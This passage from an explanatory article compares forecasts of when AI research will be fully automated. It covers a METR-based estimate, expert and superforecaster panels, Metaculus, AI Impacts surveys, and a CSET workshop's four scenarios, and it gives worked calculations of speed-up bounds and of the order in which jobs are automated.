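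If METR would make such a mistake only 1% of the time, the chance would be 71%. These error rates are invented, and the model's 4% did not reflect the authors' whole opinion. They looked for faults in the model that would explain the surprise, but reached no firm conclusion. Still, the calculation shows that confidence in a 2027 date must depend largely on confidence in METR's measurement.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, is slightly less confident, at a little under 50% for 2027. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat 2027 as the expected date when it is only one serious possibility. He argues that when progress is accelerating, a small change in the rate of acceleration can greatly change when a milestone is reached.

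### Panels, prediction sites and surveys

Larger groups of forecasters give later dates, but mostly for different events. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts as well as superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions. The website Metaculus combines its users' predictions. The table also includes the overall dates from AI Impacts' latest survey of AI researchers.

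| Source | When asked | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI passes a set of language, exam and game tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | A general AI passes harder tests and can assemble a model car | October 2032 |
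| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 |

None of these questions is about AI research alone. The later Metaculus date requires robotics, which an AI researcher doesn't need. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers AI research along with every other office job, so its date depends on whichever of them is hardest to automate. Its experts also gave only an 80% chance that the event would happen before 2100. Combined with the median, that implies a chance of about

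0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

that it will happen by 2050, so the year with an overall even chance is later still.

The forecasters answered all of these questions before METR published its study of Anthropic, and new evidence may bring their dates forward. Different definitions can't easily explain the whole gap between the forecasts. If 2027 and 2050 were both right, a company would automate AI research and then need more than twenty years to automate the remaining office jobs. Lifland and colleagues expect that to take closer to a year. The two groups must therefore disagree about how soon AI can do research, how much that would speed up everything else, or both.

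### Whether new evidence can settle the dispute

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automating AI research for company staff, academics, officials and forecasters. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that participants easily talked past one another because they had different ideas of how automation would proceed. They describe four:

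- AI does more and more of the research, and each improvement speeds up the next, until people play almost no part.
- AI does more and more of the research, but the improvements are too small to keep the process going, and progress levels off.
- AI never learns to do some parts of the work, so those parts limit the pace.
- Progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so people remain essential even if progress is fast.

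Experts outside the workshop give an equally wide range of possibilities. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow or stop, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically.

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled is compatible with all four ideas. Take the third, and suppose that people must do a share s of the work while AI does the rest instantly. The largest possible speed-up is then 1/s, so a speed-up of 1.7 shows only that s is below

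1 / 1.7 = 59%

A fivefold speed-up would be possible even if AI could never do as much as 20% of the work, and a tenfold speed-up even if it could never do 10%. An early acceleration would therefore be consistent with both eventual full automation and a permanent bottleneck.

Toner and colleagues found that people who expected fast AI progress and people who expected slow progress could both explain away evidence against their view. In 2025, models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. Sceptics could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while optimists could blame poor software tools and predict that models would soon catch up. Models have since become much better at operating computers, as GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 shows, so the optimists were largely right about this example. But sceptics can point to another weakness, such as research judgement. When AI takes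 over more research tasks, they can also argue that these were the easiest to describe and check, and that the remaining tasks are different in kind.

The most useful evidence about when AI research will be fully automated may come very late. Toner and colleagues describe AI research as a ladder with four rungs: engineering, running experiments, having ideas, and setting the direction. Full automation requires the top rung, but tests may show little progress there until shortly before AI reaches it. They suggest measuring, in the meantime, how long AI takes to climb from one rung to the next. This would be a good guide to when full automation will arrive only if the later steps are not much harder than the earlier ones.

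Some evidence could still separate the four ideas. If progress keeps creating work for people, researchers should keep moving to new tasks as agents take over their old ones. If progress is levelling off, AI's share of the research should keep growing while the overall speed-up stays flat. Toner and colleagues recommend tracking researchers' tasks and the pace of progress. They also recommend tracking hiring, since a company that expects to automate engineering soon might replace junior engineers with research scientists. Hiring could be a slow signal, however, because a company can stop relying on researchers long before it dismisses them.

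The autumn of 2026 partly tested the workshop's conclusion. Lifland and Erdil mainly changed their forecast dates, while Patel also gave up the belief that AI must learn on the job first. So evidence can change people's basic idea of how automation works, though it seems to change their dates more easily.

### Dates and order are separate questions

Someone can be very unsure when AI research will be automated and still be fairly confident that it will come before accounting. Many possible delays would affect both, such as a shortage of chips or a missing ability that both jobs need. Suppose that these shared causes give each date a standard deviation of five years, and that causes specific to each job add one year. The uncertainty in each date is

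√(5² + 1²) = 5.1 years

In the gap between the two dates the shared causes cancel out, which leaves

√(1² + 1²) = 1.4 years

If the best guess is that AI research will be automated two years before accounting, and the error in that gap is normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 1.4 years, the chance that AI research comes first is 92%. But if the causes of error specific to each field had a standard deviation of five years each, the standard deviation of the gap would be 7.1 years and the chance would fall to 61%.

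Better forecasts of the shared causes, such as the supply of chips, would therefore do little to show the order in which jobs will be automated. Forecasters need evidence about how the jobs differ. One difference is the availability of what Toner and colleagues call last-mile data. An AI company already has this data for its own research but may have to collect it for every other industry. How long this would delay automation elsewhere depends on how much AI systems learn from each example, and on whether they can practise in simulation or have to learn by slow trial and error in the real world. Some workshop participants thought it obvious that AI good enough to automate AI research would succeed at many other tasks, while others thought this would take substantial effort in each new field.

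Which work is automated first also matters less if automating AI research speeds it up sharply. Suppose that automating accounting would still take ten years at the old pace. It would take one year if automated research made progress ten times faster, or five if a shortage of computing power limited the speed-up to a factor of two.
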